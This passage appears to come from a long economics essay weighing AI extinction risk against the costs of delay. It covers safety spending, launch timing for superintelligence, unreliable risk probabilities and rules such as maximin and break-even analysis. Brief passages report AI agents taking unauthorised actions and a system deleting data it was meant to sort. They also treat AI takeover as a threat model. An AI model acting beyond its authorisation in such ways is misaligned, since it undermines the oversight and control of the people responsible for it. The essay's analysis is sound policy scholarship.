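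Most of these assumptions are cautious. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the risk reduction. With that estimate, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs. But both estimates of the risk reduction are judgements. To defend the lower one, they ask readers to picture a large set of worlds like ours and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, but nobody can check whether the claim is true.

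Under Jones's far less optimistic baseline assumptions, spending $400 billion, about 1.4% of a year's US GDP, would lower the risk by only about 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth of the minimum reduction Shulman and Thornley expect. Shulman and Thornley's package targets nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI, so some difference is reasonable. But the gap is large enough to determine whether the spending is worthwhile, and it comes from different assumptions about effectiveness, not different views about the value of life.

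The analysis also covers little that is specific to AI. Only about $10 billion of the package's $320 billion in itemised costs is for AI. On the same cautious figures, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it had about one chance in 65,000 of preventing a global catastrophe. Safety research might well meet that standard, but the result doesn't apply to licensing or a halt to development, which the package leaves out and which would cost much more.

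The case for the pandemic measures is easier to check. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is therefore worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures cost. Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, so the measures would have to prevent only a fifth of them to achieve that reduction. There is no comparable record for estimating how often AI disasters happen or how many a policy would prevent.

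### Average and marginal returns

A package can pass a cost-benefit test even though some of its parts fail. The invented licensing law from earlier costs $400 billion and brings $340 billion in benefits, while the invented audit duty costs $5 billion and brings $68 billion. If their effects on the risk add together, adopting both costs $405 billion and brings $408 billion in benefits, so the package passes by $3 billion. Dropping the licensing law raises the net benefit to $63 billion.

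The same thing could happen in Shulman and Thornley's package. On their cautious assumptions, its benefits are only about 1.6 times its costs. If some measures are much better than average, others must be worse, and the worst may not be worth funding. A government should therefore ask what each measure adds to the ones it has already adopted. The answer depends on the order of adoption, because two measures that would prevent the same accident are worth less together than the sum of their separate benefits.

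The more favourable estimate weakens this objection. If the package's benefits are 20 times its costs, a measure with a tenth of the average benefit-cost ratio would still pass. But this assumes the optimistic estimate of effectiveness is right, and a single estimate for the whole package doesn't show how much each measure reduces risk. In AI policy, a legislature needs to know this to choose between an audit duty, a reporting rule and a research grant.

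### Paying to remove a nearly negligible risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach much more extreme conclusions with the same general method. They imagine a social planner, a decision-maker who acts for everyone, facing an AI that has taken over the economy. Consumption grows very fast forever if the AI serves human interests, but humanity dies out, immediately or later, if it doesn't. The planner can give up a fixed share of consumption every year, forever, to remove the danger completely.

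Growiec and Prettner's main estimates use logarithmic utility. With growth of 30% a year and a discount rate of 3%, the planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. They also consider a risk they describe as seemingly almost negligible, which rises with consumption toward a ceiling of one in a million a year. The planner would give up between 0.2% and 86% of consumption to avoid this risk, depending on the growth and discount rates.

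The figures for this small risk seem to have been calculated with a ceiling of one in 100,000. Recalculating them with a ceiling of one in a million gives a range of about 0.02% to 18%. That is still a lot to pay every year, forever, to avoid such a small risk, and several assumptions raise the estimates.

The highest figure combines growth of 40% a year with a discount rate of 0.2%. After 500 years, consumption would be about 10^87 times today's. Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so the planner keeps counting these gains, and the low discount rate gives distant centuries a lot of weight. The planner is therefore paying mostly to protect the immense wealth of people who don't yet exist. When the growth and discount rates are both 5%, the payment is only 0.2%, even at the higher risk.

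The planner's payment also removes the risk with certainty. Jones asks how much each dollar reduces the risk, whereas Growiec and Prettner calculate the most that people would pay for complete safety. That amount is an upper limit on a worthwhile budget, and the right budget is far below it if nobody knows how to make AI safer or if a small amount of money would be enough. Growiec and Prettner therefore need evidence about what more money would achieve to support their conclusion that current underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal".

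The remaining assumption is the value of life, which Jones sets at $10 million, or about 4.5 years of consumption for each of 40 remaining years of life. Growiec and Prettner instead assume that life is worth nothing at a subsistence level of consumption, and derive its value at higher levels from the utility function. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence amount. A year of life is then worth about 11 years of consumption if relative risk aversion is 1 (logarithmic utility), about 430 if it is 1.5, and about 47,000 if it is 2.

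This explains why the planner would give up almost everything when risk aversion is above 1. Jones also uses a risk aversion of 2, but it has no such effect because he fixes the value of life separately. People who valued a year of life at 47,000 years of consumption would never get into a car to save time. The assumption also affects whether the planner would allow the AI to be built. With growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, the planner accepts up to a 45% chance of immediate extinction if risk aversion is 1, but only 0.28% if it is 1.5.

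Growiec and Prettner say that even Yann LeCun's estimate of extinction risk, which is below 0.01%, would justify giving up at least 10% of consumption a year. But their calculation assumes that AI has already taken over and that humanity then has about a 2% chance of extinction. In their illustration of LeCun's view, a takeover has only a 0.5% chance, which makes the overall risk 0.01%. The sacrifice they report is therefore for avoiding a risk 200 times as high as the one they attribute to him.

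### A minister's use of the estimates

In May 2026, Andrew Leigh, an economist and serving Australian minister, brought this literature to a wider audience in a University of Tasmania lecture, *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). He argued that economists had neglected extinction because their methods suit small changes and recoverable losses. A recession ends and a country can rebuild after a war, but extinction removes all later consumption and well-being.

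Leigh relied on Jones to argue that large spending is justified even if future generations are given no weight. He cited Jones's figure of 1% of GDP a year and said the baseline calculation gives more than 8%. The 8% figure is actually the average of the simulations, and the baseline is 15.8%. Counting all ten years of costs undermines both figures. Leigh noted that the result points in the same direction as Weitzman's dismal theorem without depending on it. He also cited Growiec and Prettner, and compared advanced AI to a bridge that halves travel time but has a tiny chance of collapsing with everyone on it.

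Leigh's lecture also considered future people. He mentioned an estimate that they could outnumber everyone born so far by a billion billion to one, and found it hard to believe that their lives have no value. He also argued against discounting lives as if they were income, pointing out that at a discount rate of 5% a year, Christopher Columbus would be worth more than all 8 billion people alive today. The lecture therefore includes an astronomical loss as well as the finite one, although Leigh presents the finite one as sufficient.

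Part of the case for government action is that markets will supply too little AI safety work. A company that builds a more capable AI keeps much of the profit, while the benefits of safety research spread to its rivals and to other countries. Markets also supply too little of other things that benefit people who don't pay for them, which is a standard argument for public funding. This argument doesn't depend on the size of the loss, so it would apply even to AI accidents that killed a few hundred people.

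Leigh wanted governments to take prevention more seriously and to ask how a new technology changes the yearly chance of extinction, as well as how it affects jobs and growth. He added that not every remote danger deserves an outsized response. For AI, he listed mostly limited measures, including alignment research, testing before release, monitoring and international transparency, though he also suggested slowing or closely examining the use of AI to build more powerful AI. He did not propose a spending target or a halt to AI development.

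Leigh put particular weight on cooperation, which makes economic sense for a country of Australia's size. Australia has about a twelfth of the population of the United States, so the reduction in risk that Shulman and Thornley value at $646 billion for Americans would be worth about $54 billion to Australians at the same value per life. That would justify paying a share of a $400 billion package, but not all of it. Leigh suggested that Australia specialise in a field such as cyber security, biosecurity or AI evaluation, and work with the other members of the international network of AI safety institutes.

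## Large stakes on the side of faster AI development

If advanced AI goes well, it might bring enormous gains, and a policy that delays those gains causes a loss. An analyst who counts an astronomical loss from extinction also has to count the losses from delay, some of which are astronomical too.

### Lives lost to delay

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many lives humanity forgoes by delaying settlement of the stars. The Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has roughly 10^13 stars. If computers built around each star performed 10^42 operations a second, and simulating a human mind took 10^17 operations a second, they could run 10^38 minds at once. Humanity would then forgo about 10^38 lives for each century of delay, or 10^29 a second. Even without simulated minds, and with only 10 billion people living around each star, it would forgo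 more than 10^13 lives a second.

Bostrom concluded that total utilitarians should choose safety whenever it conflicts with speed, even though these figures seem to make faster technology more urgent than anything else. Total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of well-being across all lives, present and future. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the well-being the future could hold, while extinction loses all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years.

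That comparison assumes that waiting is safe. Toby Ord's estimates put the existential risk from causes other than AI at about 7% this century, or 0.07% a year. If safe advanced AI would end those other risks, each year of delay lowers humanity's chance of survival by about 0.07 percentage points. Cutting AI risk by one percentage point would then justify a delay of up to about 15 years. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) compares the same two dangers. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that people who cared only about their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

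Speed matters more on person-affecting views, which hold that people have duties to those who exist or will exist, but no reason to create additional happy lives. If nobody alive today could live long enough to benefit from settling space, each person would lose about 40 years of life to extinction, which Bostrom put in the same range as the harm from poverty and disease. But he thought it unreasonable to put the chance that medicine will keep some of them alive that long below 1%. If they might then enjoy billions of years of excellent life, even a 1% chance has an enormous expected value, and they have a strong reason to want the technology soon. Like the arguments for reducing extinction risk by a tiny amount, this argument relies on a small chance of an astronomical benefit, but it favours speed.

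### Growth against extinction

Before he modeled safety spending, Chad Jones studied how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. He published that work in an economics journal as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024). The calculations used here come from the 2023 working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*.

In the simpler of Jones's two models, people choose how long to run a powerful AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. They should continue until the 1% risk matters more to them than another 10% of consumption, which happens when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at $250,000, which is currently about six years of consumption at the average of about $40,000 a year.

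With logarithmic utility, the value of a year of life rises very slowly as people get richer. It reaches ten years of consumption only when consumption is 55 times today's, after 40 years of growth and a 33% risk of extinction. This is essentially the gamble that Platypus Economics describes. If relative risk aversion is 2, people should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and they have run a 4% risk of extinction. If it is 3, they should stop after about two and a half years and a 2% risk. Even with logarithmic utility, they should never start if the yearly risk is 2%, because life is already too valuable to justify that risk.

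The other model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at the start, in return for permanently faster growth. With a risk aversion of 2 and today's consumption set to 1, a year of life at consumption *c* has a utility of 7 − 1/*c*. A year today is therefore worth 6, and no increase in consumption can raise that above 7. Jones reduces the weight of future years by 2% a year, half for mortality and half for discounting (net of births). The total value of the future is then 325 with ordinary growth of 2% a year and about 342 with growth of 10%. It cannot exceed 350, even if consumption becomes infinite on the first day.

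Society should accept the gamble if the risk is below

1 − (value of the future without AI)/(value of the future if AI succeeds).

For 10% growth this is 1 − 325/342, or 4.9%. For infinite consumption it is only 7.1%, because people already expect 93% of the most that wealth could give them.

This ceiling doesn't apply to longer lives. If AI also halves mortality, from 1% a year to 0.5%, the discount rate on future years falls from 2% to 1.5%, and the value of the future rises to about 458. The acceptable risk is then 29%. The extra years alone make the future a third more valuable, which justifies a risk of up to 25% even if nobody gets richer. As Jones puts it, mortality and extinction are in the same units, since both are chances of dying.

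| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

In a 2025 presentation, Jones summarised the acceptable risk from growth alone as "2% or less" for a risk aversion of 2 or 3, but the table supports that figure only when risk aversion is 3.

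If utility is exactly logarithmic, infinite consumption has infinite value, and society should accept any extinction risk below 100% to get it. This argument has the same structure as Pascal's wager, with AI providing the infinite reward. Jones finds the result unappealing and takes it as a reason to assume higher risk aversion, which keeps utility bounded.

Giving more weight to the future can support either side. If AI makes people richer but doesn't lengthen their lives, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the discount rate falls, because a lower rate gives more value to the future that extinction would destroy. If AI halves mortality, a low enough discount rate raises the acceptable risk above 90%, even with a risk aversion of 3. This is partly because Jones holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. But he finds a similar effect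 without endless growth: if the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespan, the population eventually doubles, and a utilitarian who doesn't discount the future would accept a risk of up to 50%.

These are all choices between using AI now and never using it. Jones notes that waiting until people can make it safer might be better than either. Houlden's "The AI Dilemma" (2024) extends the model to let safety improve during a pause. After correcting an error in the code in August 2025, Houlden found that pausing was the best choice in some cases.

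### How long to wait

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers when to build superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. He takes a person-affecting view, counting only the interests of people now alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since everyone now alive will die of something without better medicine.

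He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. People now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, so that everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. An immediate launch raises life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

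Bostrom doesn't recommend accepting a 97% risk, and most of the paper allows for the possibility that waiting makes a launch safer. Suppose that people face a yearly risk of death *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after a successful one, and that safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe at a constant rate λ. Life expectancy is highest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + λ).

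Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1/40 and *m*₁ at 1/1,400. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, people should launch once the risk is about 19%. If it removes half of the remaining risk each year, they should wait until the risk is about 3%. The table shows how long it takes to reach these levels from different starting risks.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
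|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The waits are longest when the initial risk is high and safety work is slow but still useful. A short wait is enough when safety work progresses very fast, and when it progresses very slowly, people die waiting for little improvement in safety.

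However, the model overstates how many people would die during a short wait. A constant yearly death risk of 1/40 would mean 200 million deaths a year among 8 billion people. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the population. The actual rate is lower because most people with decades left to live will die near the end of that time. If the death rate starts at today's level and rises slowly as the present population ages, the best wait for a 20% risk that shrinks by 10% a year is about ten years instead of eight months. With an initial risk of 5%, launching at once would still be best.

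How people value extra years matters as much as the death rate, and changing assumptions about it can change the best launch date without any new information about AI. Suppose the initial risk is 50% and safety work removes 1% of the remaining risk each year. In the basic model, people should launch at once. If they discount future years at 3%, they should wait 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good as life now, they should again launch at once. If, in addition, each extra year matters a little less to them than the one before, they should wait 4.4 years.

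A further version separates the time before the technology exists from the pause that follows, and Bostrom summarises its result as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest just after researchers have a finished system to study. In a scenario where the technology is five years away and the initial risk is 20%, the best policy is to pause for about nine months once the system is ready. If people could also speed up development, the best policy would be to skip the five years entirely and then pause for 1.3 years.

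That advice depends on Bostrom's assumptions that safety work would speed up as he describes and that whoever controlled a finished superintelligence would agree to pause. In a version with safety tests, the best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. He points out that the tests help only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

Medical advances made without superintelligence would weaken the case for developing it quickly. Bostrom suggests that if people were confident such advances would slow ageing by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years to launch superintelligence might make sense. He shows how lower death rates would justify longer waits, but he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is.

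The best launch date also differs from person to person. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they have more reason than young, comfortable people to want an early launch. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore favour an earlier date. Stated views don't always follow this pattern. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, writes in *Full speed ahead* that he worries about dying in an AI catastrophe before he is 65, and calls the accelerationism he finds in Bostrom's paper abhorrent.

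### Whose interests should count

Bostrom also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI safety write, and commenters disputed whether anyone should judge policy this way. Jan Kulveit objected that the paper measures only the length and quality of people's lives, when people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Kulveit also expected readers to take a vague case for acceleration from the paper despite its caveats. Bostrom replied that he was working out the implications of one moral view, which he doesn't consider complete, and agreed that people might misuse the result.

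Another critic said that the assumptions already contain the answer, since people should obviously gamble almost everything on AI if only the present generation matters and only AI can make it nearly immortal. The critic added that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have bet humanity's survival on very slim chances of immortality.

The arithmetic supports this objection. Suppose a successful launch has only a 1% chance of leading to lives of 1,400 years, and otherwise people still live 40 more years. Life expectancy after a successful launch is then about 54 years, and people should accept up to a 25% chance of immediate extinction to get it. As in Pascal's mugging, a small chance of an enormous gain determines the result unless there is a limit on how much extra years can count.

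The two sides also disagreed about how much governments and voters care about future generations. The critic pointed to plans for nuclear waste and climate change, and predicted that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on present citizens than on future ones, and often leave later generations with large debts. A commenter on his side cited falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest terms.

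Both sets of observations fit the view that most people care about humanity's future, but not nearly as much as a total utilitarian does. Cost-benefit analysis can include this concern through willingness to pay. An analyst can add what people would pay to ensure that humanity continues to the value they place on their own survival, without counting the interests of the unborn. Neither side estimated this amount, which could change the best launch date considerably.

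### The deaths that a delay would cause

The public case for faster AI development can be made without a timing model. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book against superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it, and that 170,000 people die every day while humanity lacks it.

Like a claim that a safety law would save lives, this argument should be judged by how many deaths a particular policy would cause or prevent. If a one-year pause delayed cures for almost every cause of death by a year, up to 62 million people would die who could otherwise have been saved. To save as many people now alive, the pause would have to lower the risk of extinction by nearly 0.8 percentage points. If AI could prevent only half of those deaths, a reduction of 0.4 percentage points would be enough.

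The full 170,000 a day is therefore an upper limit. It applies only if the launch would succeed, the cures would reach everyone, and nothing else would produce them. A pause that applied only to the most capable general systems might also leave medical research with narrower AI largely unaffected. The cures would not have to arrive on launch day, because if they take ten years to develop and distribute, a year's delay at the start still postpones them by a year.

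Even a brief delay can offset the benefit of a policy that reduces risk only slightly. The hypothetical audit duty from earlier lowers the risk of extinction from 10% to 9.998%, which saves 160,000 of the 8 billion people now alive in expectation. If the audit duty delayed the cures by one day, the delay could cause as many deaths as the policy prevented. The licensing law lowers the risk to 9.99% and saves 800,000 lives in expectation, so a delay of about five days would cancel out its benefit. An audit carried out while development continued might cause no delay.

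The table shows the longest delay at which each policy would still be worthwhile, ignoring its financial cost and assuming that AI would prevent nearly all deaths if it went well.

| What the analyst counts | Audit duty | Licensing law |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths of people now alive | About 1 day | About 5 days |
| All future lives, if safe AI would end other extinction risks of 7% a century | 11 days | 55 days |
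| All future lives over a billion years, with no other extinction risks | 20,000 years | 100,000 years |

The two policies lower extinction risk by the same amount in every row. The acceptable delay for the audit duty rises from a day to 20,000 years only because the analyst counts different people and makes different assumptions about the danger of waiting. If the stakes were infinite on both sides, the expected value would be undefined and the analyst couldn't calculate an acceptable delay.

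Anyone who cites trillions of future lives as a reason to slow AI has to explain why the dangers of waiting are small. If people instead argue for speed because 170,000 people die each day, they have to explain why a launch now would probably succeed. Both arguments depend on how much a given delay would lower the risk and how much longer or better people's lives would be if AI went well, and nobody has measured either.

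## Unreliable probabilities and rules for deciding without them

Nobody has measured the probability of extinction from AI either, and some researchers think the published estimates are too poor for governments to use. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for this view. Their concern is public policy, where officials may impose burdens on people who don't believe the forecast. They don't object to academic forecasting or to companies using forecasts in their own decisions.

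### The case against the estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a probability estimate has no authority by itself. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for the evidence.

Insurers can reliably estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. Choosing a different group might change the estimate by about 20%, which insurers can tolerate. For extinction from AI, forecasters have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps to predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

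A reliable theory can make up for missing experience. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how much rarer large ones are. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. The risk from AI depends on technical progress and on how people govern AI, but researchers have no agreed model of either.

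The remaining source of probabilities is personal judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament lasting several months that paid participants for persuading others, but few people changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Among the superforecasters, who tend to have training in combining information and avoiding common biases, the median was 0.38%, and three-quarters gave 1% or less.

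Track records show whose judgement to trust about elections, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that track records can show this for AI risk. They imagine two forecasters who answer different sets of questions. One always gives the true probability, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster had the better score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect a habit of exaggerating rare risks.

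That conclusion is too strong. If both forecasters answer the same questions, about 100,000 are enough, because luck on the common events then affects both of them equally. Checking only the rare events is easier still. If the second forecaster gives 1% to each of a thousand events, he expects ten to happen, but in this example only about five will. A few hundred questions would be enough to identify someone who gave 1% to events with a one-in-a-million chance. However, scoring cannot show that skill at forecasting wars or elections carries over to superintelligent AI, so the objection about reference classes still applies.

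Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. The scoring rules may add to the bias. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives zero to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so someone who is unsure has a reason to give a higher estimate. But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that the rule rewards people for reporting the mean of their range, which is the figure an expected-value calculation needs. The mean can be well above the median. If someone spreads belief evenly across the orders of magnitude between 0.01% and 10%, the median is about 0.3% but the mean is 1.4%.

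The rest of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about legitimacy. They hold that a government shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that it needs especially good reasons when a restriction hurts some people more than others. Their example is restricting the open release of AI models, which would hurt the people and companies that benefit from open models. They therefore place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, and favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

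They also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader of the essay asked how they could know that if the risk is so hard to estimate. The question is fair because a confident claim about the direction of the effect also needs evidence.

### Acting on poor estimates

The law professor Matthew Tokson replied on the website Lawfare in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). He imagines that government scientists report a substantial risk of enormous harm from a new technology but can't say exactly how large it is. He thinks it would be absurd for the responsible agency to wait for an exact figure before acting. Governments already act on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without precise probabilities. And if a law were illegitimate whenever reasonable people could reject the beliefs behind it, a great many existing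 laws would be illegitimate too.

Tokson accepts that AI is more uncertain than his other examples, and that a rule may still fail because its costs are too high. He is less careful with the survey evidence, writing that a majority of AI experts put the risk at 10% or more. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median reached 10% on only one version of the question.

He also argues that people can estimate the risk by dividing it into parts, estimating the chance of each, and multiplying the results. For the chance that someone builds an AI more capable than people, they can look at games such as chess and Go, where machines already win. For the chance that it pursues the wrong goals, they can look at failures of present systems, such as one that was supposed to sort data quickly but deleted it instead. For the chance that humanity then dies out, they can look at what people have done to other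 species, which now go extinct at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate.

This makes an estimate easier to examine, but not necessarily more precise. Suppose an analyst puts the three parts at 30%, 20% and 20%, each assuming the one before has happened. The product is 1.2%. If each figure could be three times too high or too low, the product could be anywhere from 0.04% to 32%. Rejecting one of the comparisons, for instance because rats on an island are a poor guide to superintelligent AI, can change the answer even more.

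In 2026, AI developers disclosed that some of their agents had taken actions nobody had authorised. These cases are relevant to the second of Tokson's parts because they are direct evidence that developers don't fully control their existing systems, which is better evidence than an analogy with corporations or invasive species. An analyst who had put that part at 20% might reasonably raise it to 40%, doubling the product to 2.4%.

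The cases provide little evidence about the other two parts. An agent that exceeds its instructions may have no ability to kill large numbers of people, and the systems involved were far less capable than those in the extinction scenarios. Somebody noticed the disclosed cases, which is mildly reassuring about oversight, but undetected cases would leave no record. The evidence is strongest on smaller harms. With enough cases, researchers could calculate how often agents exceed their authority and whether a policy makes this rarer, which they can't do for extinction.

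### What a thousandfold disagreement is worth

A hypothetical rule requires outside experts to test the most capable AI systems before release and developers to fix any serious failures. It costs $10 billion and removes 1% of whatever risk of extinction there is. As before, the deaths of all 340 million Americans count as a loss of $3,400 trillion. The table shows how the rule's value depends on the estimate of the risk.

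| Chance of extinction without the rule | Benefit of removing 1% of it | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $3.4 billion | −$6.6 billion |
| 0.38% (median superforecaster) | $129 billion | $119 billion |
| 3% (median AI expert) | $1.02 trillion | $1.01 trillion |
| 10% | $3.4 trillion | $3.39 trillion |

The value of the same proportional cut in risk changes a thousandfold between the top and bottom rows. This wouldn't matter if the worst that AI could do was an accident costing $1 billion, because removing 1% of the risk would be worth between $1,000 and $1 million, too little to justify spending $10 billion. With $3,400 trillion at stake, an official who believes the risk is 10% when it is really 0.01% might approve a $3 trillion programme whose benefits are worth $3.4 billion.

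The estimate matters most when the stake is large but limited. For the testing rule, raising the estimate from 0.01% to 10% changes the decision only if the stake is between $10 trillion and $10,000 trillion. Above that, the rule passes even at 0.01%, and if the stake is infinite, the estimate doesn't matter.

The 1% cut is as uncertain as the risk itself. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that a policymaker needs to know what would happen without the policy, which is unusually hard to define for AI. Companies already try to make their systems controllable because customers want products that follow instructions. A testing rule might only duplicate work developers would do anyway.

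### Maximin and precaution

Economists call uncertainty of this kind Knightian, after Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished it from risks with known odds, such as a bet at roulette. Under Knightian uncertainty nobody can give well-founded probabilities, so some theorists recommend rules that don't use them. One such rule, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Tokson recommends maximin for AI, and interprets it as favoring regulation over waiting if regulation reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe.

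But maximin doesn't support the testing rule. The worst outcome is extinction with or without the rule, and the rule adds $10 billion in testing costs. Maximin ignores how likely each outcome is, so making extinction less likely doesn't help the rule, and it ranks below having no rule because of its cost. Only a policy that made extinction impossible could do better, and no real law would achieve that.

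A later version applies the same caution to probabilities instead of outcomes. An analyst collects all the probabilities that seem reasonable, calculates each option's expected loss under the probability that is worst for that option, and picks the option with the smallest loss. If the reasonable range is 0.01% to 10%, the analyst judges the testing rule at 10%, and it passes easily. The most pessimistic estimate that anyone includes in the range therefore determines the choice.

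Even this version supports the testing requirement only if the analyst is sure that testing works. If testing might plausibly achieve nothing, the worst case under the requirement is a 10% risk and a wasted $10 billion, which is worse than doing nothing. If the requirement might also drive development towards less careful companies, it looks worse still. An analyst who is consistently pessimistic about both AI and regulation tends to favour the status quo.

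The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long criticised broad versions of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should avoid an activity until they know it is safe. Precautions create dangers too, so the principle can forbid both acting and not acting. He defends a narrower version for catastrophic harm. When regulators can't assign probabilities to the worst scenarios, they should give those scenarios special attention and may pay extra to prevent them, but they still have to consider the costs and new risks of prevention.

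The testing rule does fairly well by this standard. It costs about $29 per American, and a legislature could repeal it. The main new risk is delay. On the most generous view of what AI could cure, about 5 million people might die if testing held back nearly every life-saving treatment for a month. The rule would save more lives than that only if the risk of extinction was above about 6%. If testing took a week and the system had no medical use, this risk of delay would largely disappear. A worldwide halt would be much harder to defend, because its costs and worst cases are much larger.

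Under Sunstein's principle, regulators still have to decide which worst cases deserve attention. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that governments don't worry much about an alien invasion, which, like an AI takeover, could kill everyone. Anyone who includes the takeover but leaves out the invasion is judging how likely each is, even without giving a number.

### How likely a catastrophe has to be

Break-even analysis uses ordinary cost-benefit analysis to find the lowest probability at which a policy would be worthwhile, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate the probability first. People can then argue about whether the true probability is above or below that threshold, which is often easier than agreeing on an exact figure.

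The testing rule breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by $10 billion/$3,400 trillion, or about 3 in a million. If the rule removes a share *f* of the risk, the total risk has to be at least 3 in a million divided by *f*. The table shows this break-even risk for several shares and costs.

| Share of the risk removed | Cost of $1 billion | Cost of $10 billion | Cost of $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
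| 10% | 0.0003% | 0.003% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 0.003% | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 3% | 29% |

A rule that costs $10 billion and removes 1% of the risk is worthwhile if the risk is at least 0.03%, which is less than a tenth of the median superforecaster's estimate. People who put the risk at 0.4% and people who put it at 10% should therefore both support the rule, although someone who puts it at 0.01% would object. If the rule instead cost $100 billion and removed only 0.1% of the risk, the median AI expert's estimate would barely justify it, and the median superforecaster's estimate would be too low.

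This improves on quoting a single probability because it shows which disagreements affect the decision. It also directs attention to the rule's cost and effectiveness, which people can investigate more easily than the chance of extinction. Testers can measure how often they find a dangerous fault that the developer missed, but they would still have to guess how much such discoveries reduce the risk of extinction.

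Break-even analysis is useful only if the stake is limited. If the loss includes 10^16 future lives worth $10 million each, the testing rule breaks even if it lowers the risk by one in ten trillion. Nobody can tell whether a policy lowers the risk by that much or raises it. With an infinite stake, the break-even probability is zero, and every policy with any chance of helping passes.

### Adopting a technology gradually

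In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) ask how fast people should adopt a technology while they learn whether it is dangerous. They model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and if it does, some sectors that have switched won't be able to switch back.

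A sector should switch when

yearly gain > *p* × *a* × *k* × *L*.

Here *p* is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, *a* is the yearly chance that a dangerous technology causes its disaster, *k* is the chance that the sector is then stuck with it, and *L* is the lasting loss that would follow. The yearly gain rises as the new technology improves, and each year without a disaster lowers *p*.

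In the main example, *p* starts at 20%, *a* is 5% a year and *k* is one half. After a disaster, the harm in a stuck sector is one to five times its output. *p* falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3% after 40. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, the safest sectors should switch after about 18 years, but the most dangerous should wait more than 40.

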